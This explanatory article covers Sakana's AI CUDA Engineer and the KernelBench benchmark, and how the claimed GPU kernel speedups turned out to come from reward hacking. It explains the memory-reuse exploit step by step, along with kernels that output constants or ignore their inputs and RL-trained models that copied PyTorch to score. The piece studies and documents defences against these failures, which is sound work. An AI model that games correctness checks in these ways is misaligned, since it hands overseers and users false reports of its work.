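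A custom kernel can also skip unnecessary multiplications when a matrix is diagonal, meaning that it has zeros everywhere off its diagonal. Multiplying an N×N matrix by an N×M matrix normally takes N multiplications for each number in the result. If the first matrix is diagonal, one is enough, because the others multiply by zero. Sakana's kernel does only that one, and Lange and colleagues report that it ran about 57 times as fast as the PyTorch version. With N in the thousands, a speedup of that size is plausible.

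The AI CUDA Engineer has much less to gain where experts have already tuned the standard kernel. Its best kernel for multiplying two ordinary square matrices ran at only 0.41 times PyTorch's speed. Lange and colleagues point out that the fastest matrix multiplications often depend on proprietary code that was not in the language models' training data.

### What KernelBench contains

Sakana took its tasks from *KernelBench* (Ouyang, Guo and colleagues, 2025), which measured how often language models could write correct and fast kernels for 250 PyTorch programs. Its metric, fast_p, is the percentage of generated kernels that pass the correctness test and run more than p times as fast as the baseline.

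The tasks come in three levels. Level 1 has 100 single operations, such as a matrix multiplication, a convolution (which slides a small filter across an image or other array) or a loss function. Level 2 has 100 short chains of operations that a model can try to fuse, such as a convolution followed by a normalization and an average. Level 3 has 50 larger pieces of neural networks, including complete architectures such as ResNet18. *STARK* (2025), a paper on another kernel-writing system, describes level 3 as difficult for human experts too, because of its irregular computations and memory access.

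### From PyTorch code to an archive of kernels

The first stage rewrites the PyTorch code without using the GPU. A typical PyTorch program stores a network's weights, the numbers it learned in training, inside an object. A language model turns this into a plain function that receives the weights as inputs, so that the next model doesn't have to find them. The harness compares the two versions on random inputs. OpenAI's o1, at its high-effort setting, was the only model that converted all 50 of the level 3 tasks.

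In the second stage, a model translates the function into a kernel. The prompt requires "the **exact same operation**" and doesn't mention speed. The model gets up to ten attempts, with feedback on its errors. On level 1, o1-preview translated 63 of 100 tasks with ten independent attempts and 89 when it got feedback on the last error before each new attempt.

Lange and colleagues report that o1-preview, when given feedback, translated about 91.6 per cent of the tasks. Their tables show 218 of 250, or 87 per cent. The higher figure matches the 229 tasks that at least one model translated in at least one setting.

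The third stage is an evolutionary search that starts from the working kernel. It runs for ten rounds of four proposals each, testing 40 kernels per operation. The proposals come from a mixture of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, GPT-4o, o3-mini and DeepSeek-R1. Each prompt includes ranked examples of earlier kernels that passed, along with some profiling data, which records where a kernel spends its time. Some prompts also contain a general suggestion, such as a different way to divide the work among the GPU's threads. Other prompts use crossover, in which the system groups earlier kernels by code similarity, takes the fastest from each of three groups and instructs a model to combine their strengths.

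The fourth stage reuses old kernels on new tasks. The system keeps successful kernels in an archive, finds the ones whose PyTorch code most resembles the new task, and adds them to the prompt. This produced working kernels for six of 15 operations that had previously failed. Three matched PyTorch's speed. The other three ran at 0.01x to 0.03x of that speed, which made them nearly useless as they stood.

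### The test and the clock

The harness first tested every candidate kernel for correctness, then timed it on an NVIDIA H100 graphics processor. The correctness test compared the kernel's output with PyTorch's, within a tolerance, and a kernel that failed could not serve as an example in later prompts. The harness ranked the kernels that passed by speedup alone, and this ranking determined their place in the next prompt.

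The automated pipeline therefore relied on a single test of correctness, the comparison of outputs. A wrong kernel that failed it used up one of the search's 40 proposals. A wrong kernel that passed, like the sorting program that copies its input, could become the top example for the models to imitate. It could also enter the archive and appear in prompts for other operations. The kernel also ran in the same process as the harness, which became a problem.

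The timer had a smaller weakness. Timings vary a little from run to run, so picking the fastest of 40 kernels favours those with lucky timings. *The FM Agent* (2025), a paper on a later system, lists KernelBench's original settings as ten timed runs after one warm-up run, and its own settings as 128 timed runs after 32 warm-up runs. Lange and colleagues don't say how many runs they used. This noise can't produce a 50x speedup, but it might account for part of a 1.1x speedup.

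### 186 of 250

Lange and colleagues count a task as a success if the best kernel was at least as fast as native PyTorch. The last column of the table gives the largest speedup among the kernels they highlighted at each level.

| Level | Tasks | Successes | Median speedup, all tasks | Median speedup, successes only | Largest highlighted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1: single operations | 100 | 63 | 1.13x | 1.52x | 57x |
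| 2: short chains | 100 | 93 | 1.54x | 1.63x | 112x |
| 3: larger networks | 50 | 30 | 1.29x | 1.42x | 7x |
| All | 250 | 186 | 1.34x | 1.52x | 112x |

The abstract uses the 1.52x figure, which leaves out every task where the system did worse than PyTorch. The 1.34x median is the fairer summary, although the researchers don't explain how they treated tasks where the system never produced a working kernel.

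PyTorch can also compile a network before running it, which fuses some operations. Against compiled PyTorch, the system succeeded on 149 of the 250 tasks. Its median speedup over all level 3 tasks was 0.92x, so on more than half of these large networks a user would probably have done better with PyTorch's own compiler.

Some of the successes also contain less new GPU code than the word "kernel" implies. The first ResNet18 translation in the report is a C++ program that calls PyTorch's routines for convolution, normalization and ReLU, and launches no custom kernel. It ran at 1.04x, which counts as a success. By contrast, *The FM Agent* reports a check that its kernels do not depend on PyTorch's internal tensor library, except in the code that launches them.

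Sakana also released about 30,000 of the generated kernels as a dataset and described more than 17,000 of them as "verified", meaning that they had passed the harness's comparison with PyTorch, not that anyone had read them. That count seems slightly wrong. The report lists 17,481 correct kernels and 13,134 incorrect ones, but its counts of the different kinds of error add up to 14,156. The whole discrepancy is at level 3, where the errors add up to exactly the number listed as correct, so the two columns are probably swapped in that row. Correcting this would leave 16,459 kernels that passed.

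The stated cost was about $15 in model fees per kernel, with less than two hours of running time. This must be the total for one finished kernel, including failed attempts, because $15 for each of the 30,000 candidates would come to about $450,000.

### A modest median and a spectacular headline

Sakana claimed "speedups as high as 10—100x" in its announcement, and Clark quoted the phrase in his AI newsletter, *Import AI 401*. The headline of Halfacree's trade press article, *Sakana AI Claims Its "AI CUDA Engineer" Can Deliver 10-100× Performance Gains*, omitted "as high as", though the article later reports that the gains for whole networks were much smaller, between 1.24x and 7.02x.

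Sakana AI's companion web page claims a 381x speedup for instance normalization, an operation that rescales the values in each channel of an image, and 147x for multiplying lower triangular matrices. For the same set of results, it gives medians of 1.34x and 1.52x. The revised report has the same medians but puts instance normalization at 4.13x. The median is the middle value when the tasks are sorted by speedup, so it doesn't change when one task falls from 381x to 4.13x and remains in the upper half. An average is more sensitive to extreme values. If 249 tasks had a speedup of 1.34x and one had 381x, the average would be 2.86x and the median 1.34x.

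Lange and colleagues criticize METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems and had published its own kernel experiment days earlier, for reporting average speedups, because averages make it hard to judge how robust the results are. The criticism is fair, but a headline figure taken from the maximum makes robustness even harder to judge.

In the revised report's charts, only five of the 250 tasks reach 10x. At least four of these get their speed by leaving out arithmetic that the PyTorch code performs. One is the diagonal matrix kernel, a real improvement that a programmer could use. Two others exploit steps that have no effect. One level 2 task ends by applying softmax, which turns a list of numbers into shares that add up to 1, to lists with a single entry, so the output is always 1 for any input. Sakana's kernel still contains the code for the convolution but never uses its result, so the compiler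 can delete the whole calculation. The kernel's output is correct and its reported speedup was about 84x, but computing a constant faster has no practical use.

The kernel with the 112x speedup is more troubling. It is supposed to compute a convolution, then a group normalization, then an average over all the values. Group normalization shifts each group of channels to a mean of zero, then multiplies each channel by a learned scale and adds a learned bias. If all the scales are equal, the final average is the average of the biases, whatever the input was. Sakana's kernel computes only that and ignores the input. A new PyTorch layer has every scale set to 1, so the kernel passes a test on new layers. In a trained network, where the scales differ, it would generally give wrong answers. The kernel also appeared in the second stage, before the search had selected anything for speed.

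### The safeguards in the report

Lange and colleagues knew that KernelBench contained some odd tasks, and they write that METR had removed trivial or abnormal ones from its own version. They kept all 250 so that their results would be directly comparable with the original KernelBench scores. That choice is reasonable for comparing translation rates but poor for a claim about peak speedups, because tasks with removable arithmetic produce the largest speedups.

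Their other safeguard was to test the top kernels on a variety of inputs and look them over for "exploitative/trivial CUDA code." Both checks missed problems in the highlighted kernels. Varying the input can't expose the group normalization kernel, because neither its output nor the correct output for a new layer depends on the input. The researchers would have had to vary the scales. Another highlighted kernel writes 1.0 into every position of its output, under a comment saying that the softmax of a single element is always 1. Sakana left this kernel in its revised report. The researchers also recommend careful human review before anyone deploys such kernels, and acknowledge that models "could exploit non-robust correctness tests" during their experiments.

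## February 2025: how the speedups were shown to be false

Sakana released its fastest kernels with the report on 20 February 2025, so anyone with a suitable GPU could run them. Users of the social network X could not reproduce the speedups. Within days they found a bug in one kernel and a flaw in the test that had let the kernel pass.

### Three times slower than PyTorch

The user @main_horse made the most useful check, timing a kernel with a claimed speedup of 150x and finding that it ran three times slower than PyTorch. Different machines or software versions are unlikely to explain a 450-fold difference. @main_horse then found that the kernel passed the correctness test only when PyTorch had run the same operation first. A working kernel computes its output from its inputs, so it shouldn't matter what ran before it.

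Lucas Beyer, a researcher at OpenAI, looked for the fault in the code with o3-mini-high, OpenAI's o3-mini model at its high-effort setting, and it found a bug. Sakana's search had also used o3-mini, as one of the four models that wrote the kernels. Beyer's job was easier than reviewing the whole archive, since he already knew that this kernel was suspect. A model that screened all 30,000 would surely have missed some bugs and reported others that didn't exist. But Sakana only needed to screen the few kernels with the largest speedups, and Lange and colleagues write that they did check those.

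A bug that made the kernel skip its work would explain why it was so fast, but such a kernel should fail the test. Its dependence on PyTorch running first probably explains why it passed.

### How fast could a triangular multiplication be?

The kernel was probably the one for multiplying lower triangular matrices, because its advertised speedup of 147x is the closest to 150x. A lower triangular matrix has only zeros above its diagonal, so a kernel designed for such matrices can skip every multiplication by those zeros.

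Multiplying two full N×N matrices takes N³ multiplications. If both are lower triangular, the entry in row *i* and column *j* of the product needs *i* − *j* + 1 multiplications on or below the diagonal and none above it. The total is N(N+1)(N+2)/6, or about N³/6 when N is large, so skipping the zeros reduces the work by a factor of six at most. To reach 147x, the kernel would also have needed to do the remaining multiplications almost 25 times as fast as PyTorch's routine. On ordinary square matrices, the same system's best kernel ran at 0.41 times PyTorch's speed.

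The revised report contains more believable figures for the triangular task. The first working translation ran at 0.36x, or 2.8 times slower than PyTorch, which is close to what @main_horse measured. The best kernel reached 4.41x according to the chart and 4.51x according to the text, and the search found this kernel only when it combined earlier kernels every second round. Without that step, the best result was 0.49x. All of these figures are below 6x, and they differ by a factor of more than ten between runs on one task, which is another reason to distrust a single very large speedup.

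### How a kernel that does nothing can pass

The flaw in the test is the memory-reuse exploit. *KernelBench v0.1*, an update from the Stanford Scaling Intelligence Lab, which created the benchmark, lists "no-op kernels with memory reuse" among the common forms of reward hacking (a no-op is code that does nothing).

The exploit depends on how PyTorch handles GPU memory. PyTorch stores each tensor, an array of numbers, in a block of memory. When a program no longer needs a tensor, PyTorch marks its block as free without erasing it, then gives the block to the next tensor that fits. A kernel usually gets space for its output by calling torch.empty, which reserves a block and leaves the old contents in place. This is safe for a working kernel, which overwrites every number.

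Suppose a kernel is meant to compute ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero, on the input tensor (−2, 0.5, 3). The correct output is (0, 0.5, 3), but the kernel has a bug and writes nothing.

| Step | GPU memory block | Harness's copy of the answer |
|---|---|---|
| 1. PyTorch computes the reference answer | 0, 0.5, 3 | None |
| 2. The harness copies the answer to the computer's main memory | 0, 0.5, 3 | 0, 0.5, 3 |
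| 3. PyTorch releases the block | 0, 0.5, 3 (free) | 0, 0.5, 3 |
| 4. The kernel asks for an output tensor and gets the same block | 0, 0.5, 3 | 0, 0.5, 3 |
| 5. The kernel starts and finishes without writing anything | 0, 0.5, 3 | 0, 0.5, 3 |
| 6. The harness compares the two | Match: the kernel passes | |

The Stanford lab's account agrees with most of this. It describes generated code that computes nothing and passes because the harness reads its output from the memory region that the reference implementation used. It doesn't mention a copy, so step 2 is a reconstruction. But the harness must have had the answer in a second place. If it had compared the region with itself, every kernel would have passed, and Sakana's archive lists 4,084 kernels that failed for inaccurate output.

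The timer records only the time taken to start and stop the idle kernel. The recorded speedup is PyTorch's time divided by that small figure, so it depends on how long PyTorch takes, not on the quality of the kernel. In the original KernelBench, according to the Stanford lab, PyTorch took 0.347 milliseconds to multiply two square matrices and 0.013 for ReLU. If an idle kernel takes an assumed 0.005 milliseconds, it scores 69x on the multiplication and 2.6x on ReLU. People would question the 69x but might well accept the 2.6x as good engineering, so checking only the most spectacular results could miss some cases of the same exploit.

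Random inputs, stricter tolerances and more careful timing don't catch this exploit. Ouyang and colleagues test kernels on random inputs, which catches a kernel that has memorized one answer. But if PyTorch runs on the same random input just before the kernel does, the numbers it leaves in memory are the right answer for that input, and they match exactly, so a stricter tolerance doesn't help. *Improving Efficiency of GPU Kernel Optimization Agents using a Domain-Specific Language* (2026), a paper on a later kernel-writing system, reports that Sakana averaged its timings over 2,000 runs, but a kernel that does nothing is fast in every run.

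The exact match between the new matrix multiplication kernel's large output and PyTorch's could have been a clue. Two correct programs that add many numbers in different orders usually differ slightly in the last digits because of rounding.

### Running the kernel first

When the kernel runs before PyTorch instead, it gets a block of memory left over from some unrelated calculation, containing, say, (7, 7, 7). It writes nothing, so its output is (7, 7, 7). PyTorch then computes (0, 0.5, 3), the two don't match, and the kernel fails. A kernel that computes the answer returns (0, 0.5, 3) in either order. @main_horse's observation therefore made it possible to tell a kernel that computes the answer from one that returns what PyTorch left in memory, without reading the GPU code.

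Reversing the order can still miss a faulty kernel. If the harness has already run PyTorch on the same input in the same process, perhaps to warm up the GPU, a correct answer may still be in a free block. The leftover contents can also be right by luck, for instance when both they and the answer are all zeros. Filling the output block with an absurd value before the kernel starts is a more direct test, because any number the kernel fails to write is then obvious. Running the kernel in a separate process that has never computed the answer also works.

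A kernel can also exploit leftover memory for only part of its output. If it computes the first half and stops, the second half still holds PyTorch's numbers, so the whole output passes the correctness check and the kernel takes perhaps half the time it should. This would overstate its speedup by a factor of about two, roughly the size of many real improvements.

As with the sorting program that copies its input, an ordinary bug and a search that ranks by speed are enough to produce all this. Sakana has said that the system "found" the exploit, which is fair if "the system" includes the search. Sakana has published no evidence on whether any of the models planned it.

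### METR's note of 14 February

Six days before Sakana's announcement, METR publicly described the same flaw. Its *Measuring Automated Kernel Engineering* (2025) reports an experiment in which agents optimized kernels for a filtered version of KernelBench, with up to 300 attempts per task. METR staff reviewed the solutions by hand and removed one "spurious result (which was way too fast)". They believed torch.empty had reused the memory of the correct reference solution, giving the kernel the answer "for free".

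METR found one case of the exploit, but its agents were different from Sakana's, so that case cannot show how common the exploit was in Sakana's runs. It does show that the flaw was in the usual way of testing kernels and was not specific to Sakana. METR also removed 17 solutions that used CUDA streams, which are separate queues of work on the GPU, because its timer could not measure them reliably. After these removals, the largest speedup on any task was 30x.

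Sakana's report, at least in its revised form, cites METR's post. The post came out only six days before Sakana's announcement, and Sakana's experiments may have been finished by then. But METR's method took little work, because it consisted of looking at a result that was too fast and asking why. For Sakana's largest claims, that would have meant reading two kernels, with claimed speedups of 381x and 147x.

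### From "a small percentage" to "a number of cases"

In the limitations section of Sakana's revised report, Lange and colleagues thank @main_horse for helping to expose the exploit, which they say let the system avoid the correctness check "in a small percentage of cases". They add that they have made the harness more robust "to eliminate such loopholes". Halfacree had already reported in the trade press that Sakana had thrown out some early results because the system had reused output from an earlier PyTorch run.

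The other description is a statement Sakana posted on X. *AI CUDA Engineer*, a page of notes that reproduces the post, dates it 22 February 2025, and Halfacree added the text to the top of his article on 24 February. The statement's wording is close to the report's but differs in several places.

| | Revised report | Statement on X |
|---|---|---|
| How often the memory exploit occurred | "in a small percentage of cases" | "in a number of cases" |
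| Other exploits | None listed with it | "other novel exploits in the benchmark's tasks" |
| Effect of the repairs | "to eliminate such loopholes" | "to eliminate many of such loopholes" |
| Apology | None | "We deeply apologize for our oversight to our readers" |

The statement also promised a revision of both the paper and the results. "A number of cases" is vaguer than "a small percentage" but less reassuring, and the change seems deliberate. Sakana had not said what the small percentage was a percentage of. If it meant kernels, a small percentage could affect many tasks, because the search tests 40 kernels per task and keeps the fastest, and a kernel that does nothing is nearly always the fastest. If one kernel in a hundred used the exploit, independently of the others, about a third of the tasks would have had at least one such kernel, and the search would probably have kept it.

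The exploit probably affected fewer than a third of the winning kernels. Sakana's project page kept the old peak figures, but it gives the same median speedups and the same count of 186 successes as the revised report. If a third of the winning kernels had been false, correcting them should have changed at least one of these numbers. The exploit may have affected only a few tasks, or Sakana may have corrected the peak figures without recalculating the rest. Neither document explains how the team made the corrections.

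The admission of "other novel exploits" matters more than the change in wording about memory. The memory exploit was a flaw in the harness, and a better harness removes it. The others were in the benchmark's tasks, so a kernel could use them even with a sound harness. The statement doesn't list them, but Lange and colleagues do in the paper that followed in September 2025:

- Some kernels left out operations that had no effect on the answer in the test.
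- Some hardcoded results that were right only for particular patterns of input.
- Some relied on assumptions about a network's weights that would not hold for other weights.

The last of these happened in the 112x kernel, which averages a layer's biases and ignores its input. Its output was correct under the test conditions, so no change to memory handling would have caught it. This is presumably why it remained after a revision that dealt with the memory exploit.

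The Stanford lab's list of reward hacks overlaps only partly with Sakana's. Besides memory reuse, it includes kernels that call PyTorch's own routines, kernels that contain CUDA code but never run it, and timing that misses part of the work. Sakana's first ResNet18 translation also relies on PyTorch's own routines, although Sakana did not count this as an exploit.

### What Sakana withdrew

Sakana's retraction consisted of publicly admitting that some speedups were false, apologizing, and replacing some of its claims over the following months. No journal could formally retract the report because it was on the company's own website, and Sakana did not take it down.

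Sakana's chief executive, David Ha, withdrew the claim most clearly in an interview with the newspaper Nikkei Asia. Techmeme's short summary, *Sakana CEO David Ha says its AI CUDA Engineer "cheated"*, quotes him as saying that preliminary results would be "closer to the 10% to 100% level". That is a speedup of 1.1x to 2x, compared with the 10x to 100x in the announcement. The new range includes the medians that Sakana had already published. The summary says the claim was about training, but Sakana's report covers only inference, which means running a network that has already learned its weights.

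Sakana also replaced the two peak speedups in its report, 381x and 147x, with 4.13x and, in the best of several experiments, about 4.4x. The new abstract instead claims speedups of at least 50x for fused 3D convolutions and diagonal matrix multiplication. The fused convolution is the 112x kernel, so the correction removed two false examples from the abstract but added another.

The company's various pages did not change together:

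| Document | As it stood on | What it contained |
|---|---|---|
| Project page | 14 November 2025 | 381x and 147x, the "verified" dataset, no correction |
| Report | 17 November 2025 | Speedups of at least 50x in the abstract, the memory exploit under limitations |
| Kernel archive | 10 March 2026 | The kernels, still available to download |
| Launch page | 25 August 2026 | The title and abstract of the September 2025 paper, no correction notice |

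In September 2025, Lange and colleagues wrote of "fake speedups of 50-120x" from loopholes in KernelBench. These came from kernels in a new run of their system, but the 112x convolution is in the same range and works the same way. In November, the abstract of another Sakana paper still presented such a speedup as a result. The project page also still gave the old peak figures.

The archive may matter more in practice, because other people use it. Lange and colleagues had suggested it as training data for language models, and a model trained on kernels that cheat could learn to write more of them. Sakana did not say in its statement whether it would remove any kernels. *Improving Efficiency of GPU Kernel Optimization Agents using a Domain-Specific Language* used a language model to check kernels that the archive labeled "verified", starting with the fastest for each of the 59 tasks it studied.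 If the model judged that a kernel had gamed the test or merely called PyTorch, the paper rejected it and moved on to the next fastest. The paper did not rerun the kernels, so it still relied on the speedups that Sakana had recorded.

Lange and colleagues now present only the later work on the launch page. The abstract gives no speedup figure and discusses "exploitable loopholes" in existing benchmarks. The page doesn't mention that an earlier announcement at the same address claimed speedups of 10x to 100x, or that some of them came from such a loophole.

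## 2025 and 2026: repairing the benchmark and measuring what survived

Repairing KernelBench meant fixing flawed tasks as well as the memory-reuse exploit in its test code. In a post on 14 February 2025, METR judged some of the 250 tasks to be flawed. Lange and colleagues put the number at about 40, and the Stanford Scaling Intelligence Lab puts it at 43.

### Tasks that rewarded bad kernels

Some tasks had weak baselines. If the PyTorch code does a lot of needless arithmetic, any sensible kernel looks fast.

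Other tasks had outputs so small that wrong answers could pass the test. For example, if every correct number lies between −0.01 and 0.01 and the test accepts an error of up to 0.01, a kernel that fills its output with zeros passes.

In another group of tasks, the output barely changed with the input. One KernelBench task computes the mean squared error, the average squared difference between two sets of numbers. The benchmark's default inputs are random numbers with a mean of 0 and a variance of 1. The difference between two such numbers has a variance of 2, so over a million pairs the average squared difference almost always falls within 0.01 of 2. A kernel that returned 2 without reading its input would usually pass. Some outputs were mathematically constant. For example, the *n* values that softmax produces sum to 1, so their average is always 1/*n*.

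METR also removed recurrent networks, which process a sequence step by step, if they kept their internal state between calls, because their output then depended partly on what had run before.

### KernelBench v0.1

The Stanford lab repaired these tasks where it could and replaced the rest. It moved steps that cancelled each other out, such as a softmax that always produced 1 because it came after an average. It kept some operations that METR had flagged, because real networks use them.

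The lab then resized the level 1 and 2 tasks to last between 1 and 15 milliseconds. Dozens of tasks had finished in microseconds on an H100, so launching the kernel could take longer than the computation itself. ReLU, for example, went from 0.013 to 6.97 milliseconds. Longer tasks also make an idle kernel easier to spot, because one that would have scored 2.6x on the old ReLU task would score about 1,400x on the new one.

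To help people recognize impossible results, the lab published a way to estimate the fastest time the hardware allows. Multiplying two 4,096 × 4,096 matrices in a 16-bit format takes about 137 billion arithmetic operations. An H100 can do at most about 990 trillion of these per second, so no kernel can finish in less than 0.138 milliseconds. If PyTorch takes 1 millisecond, a speedup above about 7x must be false. This check misses smaller cheats, such as a kernel that computes only half its output, relies on values left in memory for the rest, and appears to be a real 2x speedup.

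The lab's catalogue of exploits includes the memory-reuse exploit and a timing exploit, in which a kernel can run on one CUDA stream while the harness times another, so the timer stops before the kernel finishes. The lab warns that new exploits appear after each repair and are often harder to detect, and it recommends reading any high-scoring code by hand. Its new tool for drawing test inputs from several distributions is optional, and the default is still the normal distribution.

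### Kevin and the cost of a bad reward

*Kevin* (Baronio, Marsella and colleagues, 2025) used KernelBench to train a language model of the same name to write CUDA kernels by reinforcement learning, which adjusts a model's parameters to make high-scoring outputs more likely. This makes the benchmark's loopholes more serious, because reinforcement learning builds an exploit into the model, which may then repeat it on new tasks. In Sakana's search, an exploit could spread only through the examples in later prompts.

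Kevin's training gave an incorrect kernel a score of 0 and a correct one 0.3 plus its speedup, so a program that just called PyTorch scored about 1.3. In early experiments, Baronio and colleagues often saw a smaller model get this score by copying the PyTorch code, inheriting it from the reference program, or writing a broken CUDA kernel that fell back to PyTorch after an error.

They explain this by how training compares attempts. In single-turn training, the model makes 16 attempts at a task, and each score is adjusted by subtracting the average and dividing by the standard deviation. If 15 attempts fail and one copies PyTorch, the copy gets +3.87 and each failure gets −0.26. These numbers would be the same if the copy had scored 100, because dividing by the standard deviation cancels the size of the reward. Cheating is therefore reinforced most strongly when the task is too hard for the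 model, since a cheat may be the only attempt that scores anything.

Baronio and colleagues switched to a stronger starting model, QwQ-32B, so that more honest attempts would succeed. They also gave zero reward to any kernel containing PyTorch's network functions, Python's error-catching commands, or the command "pass", which the model had used when it inherited the reference program. The stronger model still cheated in a milder way on tasks with several operations, rewriting the easy ones in CUDA and leaving the compute-heavy convolution to PyTorch, until a stricter check disallowed that too.

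These rules search the program's text, so they can't detect a genuine CUDA kernel that writes a constant. They also don't address the problem of leftover memory, which Baronio and colleagues fixed separately by running the kernel before the PyTorch reference.

On 100 tasks that Kevin had not seen in training, it produced a correct kernel for 82 per cent, compared with 56 per cent for QwQ-32B. Its mean speedup was 1.10x, compared with 0.53x for QwQ-32B. These figures use the best of 16 separate attempts at each task, with eight rounds of revision per attempt. The average attempt reached only 0.40x.

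### Sakana's second measurement

Sakana published its own repair in September 2025, in the revised paper by Lange and colleagues. They ran an updated version of their system on the 200 level 1 and level 2 tasks of the original KernelBench, and its kernels averaged a 3.13x speedup. After they excluded the tasks they judged contaminated, the average fell to 1.49x.

They excluded tasks on five grounds, which they adapted from METR's:

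- All outputs were between −0.01 and 0.01.
- Outputs varied by less than 0.01 (in standard deviation) when the random seeds changed.
- Outputs were nearly uniform along a dimension of the array.
- Changing the input changed the output by less than 0.01.
- Claude Sonnet 3.7, a language model, judged the PyTorch baseline inefficient or redundant.

Their tables list 88 of the 200 tasks (44 per cent) as contaminated, twice as many as METR removed from the whole benchmark. For about 60 of the 88, the only ground was Sonnet's opinion of the baseline, so a stricter or more lenient judge could have produced an average noticeably different from 1.49x.

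If the averages are plain means over all the tasks, the excluded tasks averaged about 5.2x. A few extreme results account for much of that average. The paper shows the code of two cheating kernels with speedups of 51x and 124x. If both are from this run, removing them alone would lower the overall average from 3.13x to about 2.3x.

The exclusions also undermine the claims in Sakana's revised February report. The September list of contaminated tasks includes the fused 3D convolution and the diagonal matrix multiplication from the report's abstract, and the triangular multiplication that Sakana first advertised with a 147x speedup.

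The September paper doesn't rescore the February kernels. It reports a new search that used newer models (o3, o4-mini, Claude Sonnet 3.7 and GPT-4.1) and a different procedure. The flawed tasks inflated the new run's result from 1.49x to 3.13x. They probably inflated the February result too, but the amount could have been larger or smaller.

### A 124x kernel that computes a constant

The 124x kernel is for a six-step task. The program enlarges a block of data with a transposed 3D convolution, averages the result over its channels, adds a bias, applies softmax and then tanh (which squeezes any number into the range from −1 to 1), and multiplies by a scaling factor.

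Suppose the convolution gives 3.7 and −1.3 in the two channels at some position. Their average is 1.2, and a bias of 0.1 makes it 1.3. Because the averaging leaves a single channel, softmax receives only one number, so it divides e^1.3 by itself and returns 1. Tanh of 1 is about 0.762, and with a scaling factor of 2 the output is 1.523. Any other input, bias or set of weights also gives 1.523.

The model's kernel exploits this. Like the 84x kernel from February, it includes the loops for the convolution but never uses their result, and it writes tanh(1) times the scaling factor everywhere. That is the right answer for every input, so no input test would reject the kernel. Filtering the tasks works better, because this task fails every criterion except the first, which it passes since 1.523 isn't close to zero.

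The 51x kernel is different because it does useful work. It multiplies a diagonal matrix by an ordinary one and skips the zeros, like the 57x kernel in the February report. Lange and colleagues attribute the speedup to the benchmark's baseline, which doesn't use PyTorch's efficient way of doing this. Calling this kernel a cheat seems a bit harsh, since the speedup is fake only if taken as a speedup over efficient PyTorch code.

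However, the kernel has a separate bug that the paper doesn't list as a fault. It processes columns in blocks of 128 and, in the printed code, writes a zero at every position in the block beyond the end of the row. Because GPU memory stores rows one after another, a row of 100 columns puts 28 extra zeros at the start of the next row, where they can overwrite the correct values. With 4,096 columns, the blocks fit exactly and the bug has no effect. KernelBench tested each task at only one size, presumably one where the blocks fit.

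### The new harness and its verifiers

The new benchmark, robust-kbench, varies the input sizes and starting weights as well as the random inputs. Varying the weights can catch kernels like the 112x one from February, which was correct only when all of a layer's scales were equal.

The tasks are parts of networks that people use, including a small image classifier, ResNet-18 and a Llama language model. Some also test the backward pass, which training uses to work out how to change each weight. The harness measures running time in more than one way and collects data from NVIDIA's profiler.

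Lange and colleagues added language-model verifiers to screen proposed kernels before they run on the GPU. Testing a kernel on hardware requires at least a minute of compilation, so discarding bad ones early saves time. Each verifier checks for one kind of error, using a prompt that another model tuned on 30 kernels, half of them correct.

| Verifier | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Compilation errors | 82% |
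| Memory access errors | 80% |
| Wrong numerical results | 73% |

A coin toss would get 50 per cent. With only 30 kernels, the 73 per cent has a margin of error of about 16 points either way. It may also be too high because the researchers tuned the prompts on a set of this kind, though they report that the prompts worked on about 20 new kernels.

The verifiers raised the share of valid forward-pass kernels from 55–70 per cent to 80–85 per cent. Lange and colleagues also present them as a defence against kernels that exploit the benchmark, but the accuracy figures don't measure this. The 124x kernel compiles and returns the right numbers, so even a perfect verifier would approve it. The real defences against such kernels are excluding bad tasks and varying the test conditions.

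On twelve robust-kbench tasks, the best kernels reached speedups of up to 2.5x in the forward pass, with smaller gains in the backward pass. Some gains applied only to the input size that the search had optimized for. Kernels for layer normalization and a small linear layer slowed down at other sizes, while the kernel for a ResNet block kept its advantage. The stated cost was about $5 in model fees per kernel, a third of the February figure.

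### Kernel systems in 2026

Research on kernel writing grew quickly after this, and several of the new papers mention reward hacking. *CUDA Agent* (Dai, Wu and colleagues, 2026), from ByteDance and Tsinghua University, and *StitchCUDA* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) trained models by reinforcement learning, as Kevin's developers had. *Agentic Kernel Optimization* (Luo, Li and colleagues, 2026), *Ask, Don't Equip* (Oliaro, Lee and colleagues, 2026) and, from Amazon, *CompoundingKernel* (Qu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) each built a search around an existing model without changing the model. The table lists their main results and how each team tried to protect its measurements.

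| Source | Reported speedup | Compared with | Who measured it | Protection against cheating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dai and colleagues | 2.11x | Compiled PyTorch on KernelBench | The researchers | File permissions stop the agent from changing the test and timing scripts |
| Li and colleagues | 1.5x | Ordinary PyTorch on KernelBench level 3 | The researchers | A flagged hack earns no reward in training |
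| Luo and colleagues | 1.71x | FlashInfer, a library of fast kernels, on one operation | Contest organizers | Agents may edit only the kernel |
| Oliaro and colleagues | 1.16x and 1.46x | The expert-written FlashAttention-3 and FlashAttention-4 | The researchers | The harness searches the compiled program for banned libraries |
| Qu and colleagues | 4.40x | NVIDIA's optimized PyTorch baseline on 209 problems | NVIDIA's benchmark site | Correctness checks run outside the model, and the site repeats the test on its own machine |

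Models have become better at writing GPU kernels. In the original KernelBench experiments, Ouyang and colleagues found that models matched PyTorch in under 20 per cent of cases. In February 2025, Sakana reported beating compiled PyTorch on 149 of the 250 tasks, and Dai and colleagues now report doing so on about 242. Their abstract gives success rates of 100, 100 and 92 per cent for the three levels, but their table gives 97, 100 and 90 per cent against compiled PyTorch. The difference is small, and the table is probably more reliable.

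Outsiders have confirmed only some of these results. The contest organizers timed one of the three kernels that Luo and colleagues describe and emailed them the result. That kernel was about 1.97 times as fast as FlashInfer's on the researchers' own machine, but 1.71 times as fast in the official test. Qu and colleagues found a larger gap. One version of their kernels ran 11.2 times as fast as compiled PyTorch on their own machines, but only 4.47 times as fast on the benchmark site's basis, partly because the official baseline is faster and partly because their GPUs ran at a higher clock speed. Neither local figure was fraudulent, but anyone who saw only that figure would have overestimated the gain.

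Oliaro and colleagues write that they are releasing their kernels, harness and full logs, which lets others repeat the measurements, as @main_horse did with Sakana's kernels. Their speedups are still self-reported. The team also chose a harder comparison than most, because experts had already tuned the kernels they were trying to beat. Results are more fragile on KernelBench, where the baseline is ordinary or compiled PyTorch. Qu and colleagues cite a stricter re-evaluation in which the best KernelBench model fell from 1.43x to 0.88x, making it slower than its baseline.

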